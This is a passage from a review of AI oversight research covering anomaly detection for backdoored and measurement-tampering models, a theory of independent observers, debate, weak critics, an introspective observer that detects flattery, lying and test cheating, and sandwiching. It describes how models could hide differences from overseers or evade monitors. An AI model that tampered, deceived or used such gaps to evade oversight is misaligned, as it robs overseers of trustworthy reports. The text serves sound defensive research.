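On the diamond programs, this and three other methods beat simple fine-tuning. The paper is inconsistent about how well they did: they fall well short of a classifier trained on the true labels in the main text but come close to it in the summary table. On stories about an AI system trying to meet a profit target, the conflict method did best but was still far from perfect. No method clearly beat simple fine-tuning at spotting incorrect functions that had passed all their tests.

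The conflict method depends on the system sometimes tampering with only some of the measurements. A more capable system might leave few conflicting measurements to learn from. The tampering in these data came from code templates and written stories, not from an AI system that had learned to tamper. The methods did not train on the true labels, but the researchers used those labels to choose which methods to feature in the paper.

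More recently, researchers have looked for unusual processing of any kind. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) trained detectors to flag inputs on which a model's internal features differed from those on trusted inputs. The detectors worked well on some tasks, but none worked on every model and task. The researchers think the detectors may be useful when little is at stake.

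Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, compare inputs by how they depend on the model's weights:

1. Collect a small set of trusted examples on which the model works normally.
2. Make many small random changes to the weights.
3. After each change, measure the loss on the trusted examples and on the new input. For the new input, use the model's original answer as the label, so that nobody has to know the right one.
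4. Calculate how closely the losses rise and fall together.

The score for a new input x is, in its simplest form,

score(x) = average over trusted examples z of corr(loss on z, loss on x)

A low score means the trusted examples don't explain how the model reached its answer. The tests mostly used backdoors, which are hidden triggers that make a model misbehave. On image models, the method had an average detection rating of 0.93, compared with 0.83 for the next best method. On language models, its AUROC was at least 0.98 for each kind of backdoor, including in models trained to disguise their activations.

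These results are strong, but an unusual answer isn't necessarily wrong. Keenan and colleagues have early evidence that their method also flags images unlike those the model normally handles, and the model might still classify those images correctly. A system that outperforms experts will sometimes reach the right answer in a way unlike any trusted example. An overseer could use the score to decide which answers to investigate, but would still need a way to investigate them.

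### What a second view can add

Mahran (2026), in *What Lies Beyond Perception*, offers a general theory of when a new source of information can help. It starts from the idea that an evaluator's verdict can depend only on differences the evaluator can detect. If two situations s and s′ look the same to evaluator A, then P(s) = P(s′), where P is what A perceives. Any verdict g that A bases on those perceptions must also be the same:

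g(P(s)) = g(P(s′))

In the theory's worked example, a solution has valid or flawed reasoning and a final answer from 0 to 9, which gives 20 possibilities. An evaluator who reads only the final answer can distinguish ten groups, each containing one valid and one flawed solution. Marking final answers more carefully won't split those groups, and neither will adding a second evaluator who also reads only final answers. An observer who can judge only the reasoning splits every group in two, so the evaluator and observer together can distinguish all 20.

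A probe can serve as the second observer. Suppose the vault's camera shows the same picture whether the diamond is safe or stolen. If a probe gives different readings in the two situations, the model's activations must differ, and the overseer can tell apart cases that looked identical.

A probe can give the same reading twice even when the activations differ. It can therefore show that a model represents a difference, but it can rule one out only if it preserves all the information in the activations it reads, so an overseer who looks for signs of tampering and finds none has learned much less than one who finds some.

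Separating two groups also doesn't show which one contains the missing diamonds. The overseer still has to interpret the reading correctly, and the human simulator makes that difficult. Mahran similarly distinguishes telling two cases apart from answering either one correctly.

The theory also covers a model that manipulates one of the sources the overseer reads, such as the model's written reasoning. If the overseer compares the sources and the others remain accurate, the model can hide only differences that all the others miss. The overseer gains independent evidence from a log that the model can't edit, but not from a longer explanation, which the model also writes. A probe is independent only to the extent that the model can't shape the activations the probe reads. This is a good reason not to train a model on every source the overseer uses.

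This theory assumes perfect observers, who either see a difference or don't. Real probes give noisy readings, and the theory doesn't predict how often a particular probe will help.

### Getting evidence about the answer

If a reading of the model's internals can't show whether an answer is right, the overseer can look for evidence elsewhere. In one form of debate, a proposer gives an answer and argues for it, a critic explains why it agrees or disagrees, and a weaker judge decides whether the answer is right. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) compared this with consultancy, in which the proposer argues alone.

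They used 976 programming problems and 120 visual logic puzzles, with language models in every role. A program checked the answers, but the judges did not see the results. The gains below are in macro-F1, which here averages the judge's performance on right and wrong answers. The last two columns show how often the judge checked the solution itself before reaching a correct verdict.

| Proposer and critic / judge | Task | Gain from debate (points) | Judge checked, consultancy | Judge checked, debate |
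|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro / Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | +14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Opus 4.6 / Opus 4.5 | Logic | +15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

The first three gains are statistically significant, but the last two results aren't. The first gain fell to 7.3 points with a simpler prompt but remained significant. Where debate helped, judges accepted 7 to 10 percentage points fewer of the wrong answers, mainly because the critic gave them something specific to check, such as an input that made the program fail. The critic's first message provided nearly all the benefit, and further rounds of argument made no measurable difference.

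Debate helped only when the critic was better than the judge at recognising right answers and the judge checked what the critic wrote. An overseer needs some problems with known answers to test whether the critic is better, and then has to assume that it is still better on problems where the answer is unknown.

In the three successful pairings, the judge's score with a critic was within 3 points of the critic's own score, so an overseer could have done about as well by simply adopting the critic's verdict. A judge should be more valuable when the critic might be trying to mislead, but the experiment doesn't test that because these critics were free to take whichever side they thought right.

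Debate uses a strong critic to help a weak judge. In *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2026), a weak model instead criticises a stronger model's answer, and the stronger model then revises it. A weak critic may notice a missing condition even when it cannot solve the problem. The table gives accuracy on the first attempt.

| Test | Strong model alone | After a weak model's criticism |
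|---|---|---|
| Graduate-level science questions | 50.5% | 52.0% |
| Following instructions | 61.6% | 72.1% |
| Competition mathematics | 71.7% | 75.0% |

The gain in mathematics is two of 60 problems. The gain in following instructions is much larger, but the study had no comparison in which the strong model revised its answer without criticism. Rereading the instructions alone might have produced some of the improvement.

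Bad criticism could also do harm. The researchers compared models by the share of science questions they answered correctly at least once in 16 attempts. This share was 83.8% without criticism, 92.4% when the researchers reused the most helpful criticism and 83.3% when they reused the most harmful. They identified the helpful and harmful criticisms by checking which revisions were right, so an overseer who didn't know the answers couldn't make the same selection.

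Jin and colleagues then trained the strong model to answer as it would after good criticism. They kept a criticism for training only if the revised answer was correct, so this stage required knowing the correct answers. On held-out science questions, average accuracy rose from 38.2% to a peak of 42.7%, then fell to 39.3% by the end of training. An overseer without the correct answers wouldn't have known to stop training at the peak.

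*Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026), from the AI research organisation Transluce, takes a third approach. The researchers gave the language model Qwen3.6-27B an additional role, the observer, which answers questions about what the model does in its usual role as assistant. The observer shares the assistant's weights and can draw on the same activations, but nobody has to choose a feature or train a probe.

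In the first stage of training, the observer learned to predict what the assistant would do with a prompt and to infer hidden instructions from its replies. In the second, it learned to reason about questions such as how the assistant's behaviour would change if somebody edited the prompt. The researchers checked these predictions by running the assistant, so they needed only a record of what it did and not the right answer to the user's question.

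The observer was tested on five kinds of misconduct, including flattery, lying under pressure and cheating on programming tasks. The table gives the average AUROC for detecting this misconduct.

| Method | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Observer | 0.907 |
| Same training, but the assistant answers for itself | 0.877 |
| Training the assistant to be honest | 0.864 |
| A more capable model reads the transcript | 0.828 |
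| Activation oracle | 0.796 |
| Asking the untrained assistant | 0.776 |

Access to the model's own weights probably helped. Two larger models trained on the same data to answer questions about Qwen scored only 0.684 and 0.647. But they may have been weak comparisons, because the more capable model that only read transcripts beat both without this training. When the methods could reason before giving a probability, the observer's lead over an outside model disappeared (0.823 against 0.822). The cheating test had only 40 examples, and the researchers studied a single model.

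Training the observer also raised the score for questioning the assistant directly from 0.776 to 0.892. The researchers advise against rewarding the assistant based on the observer's reports, since the assistant might learn to evade them.

This training avoids one cause of the human simulator, but only for questions about the assistant's behaviour, because the labels come from that behaviour and not from human opinion. The observer can warn that the assistant changed its answer to please the user, which is useful to someone who doesn't know the right answer. It can't be trained this way to judge whether a new drug will work, because running the assistant again wouldn't reveal that.

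### Sandwiching with internal tools

To test whether any of these methods helps people, researchers have to withhold the right answer from the overseer but keep it for scoring. In sandwiching, experts grade the answers that non-experts reach with the model's help. In Bowman and colleagues' early trial, participants had no tools for inspecting the model's internals.

The bird study by Bogani and colleagues comes close to a sandwiching test with an internal tool, because the researchers knew the species and the participants had to work it out. But participants who could change the model's concepts did not clearly do better than those who saw only its answer, and the two groups had different instructions.

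A fairer test would give everyone the same instructions and divide them into four groups. The first would work alone, the second would see the model's answer, the third could also question the model, and the fourth could also use the interpretability tool. Comparing the last two groups would show what the tool added.

Such a test would need to be fairly large. If the true scores were 80% and 83%, researchers would need about 2,600 independent judgements per group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The bird study had about 860 judgements per group, and these weren't fully independent because each person made ten.

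Even a good result wouldn't rule out a human simulator, a tool that reports what a person would believe instead of what is true. Sandwiching should catch a tool that simulates a non-expert, because the experts would mark its mistakes as wrong. But it can't distinguish a tool that simulates an expert from one that reports the truth, because the experts would mark all the simulator's answers correct, including any that repeat their own errors.

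Researchers could partly address this by testing tools on predictions that can be checked later, since experts often get those wrong too. They could also check whether a tool's benefit shrinks as the gap in ability between the overseer and the model grows. Neither test would prove that a tool works on systems that outperform the best human experts, but a tool whose benefit disappeared as the gap grew would be a poor candidate for overseeing them.

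### When nobody needs to look inside

For some tasks, an overseer can establish that an answer is right without examining the system that produced it. A proof checker such as Lean tests whether every step of a formal proof follows from fixed rules. If it accepts a proof, the theorem follows from its stated assumptions, no matter how capable or deceptive the system that wrote the proof is. If a probe detected signs of uncertainty while the system was writing the proof, that would not be a reason to doubt the theorem.

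People still have to check that the formal statement means what they intended and that the proof doesn't rely on unwanted assumptions. That can be difficult, but it is usually much easier than following a long proof.

Ordinary software tests give weaker assurance than formal proofs because they cover only some inputs. In an example from Roger and colleagues, the tests for a function that should add two numbers check that 1 and 1 give 2 and that 2 and 2 give 4. A function that doubles the first number and ignores the second passes both tests, but it returns 2 instead of 3 for 1 and 2. If the overseer asked for a formal proof that the function returns x + y for all whole numbers x and y, the proof checker would reject any attempted proof for the doubling function.
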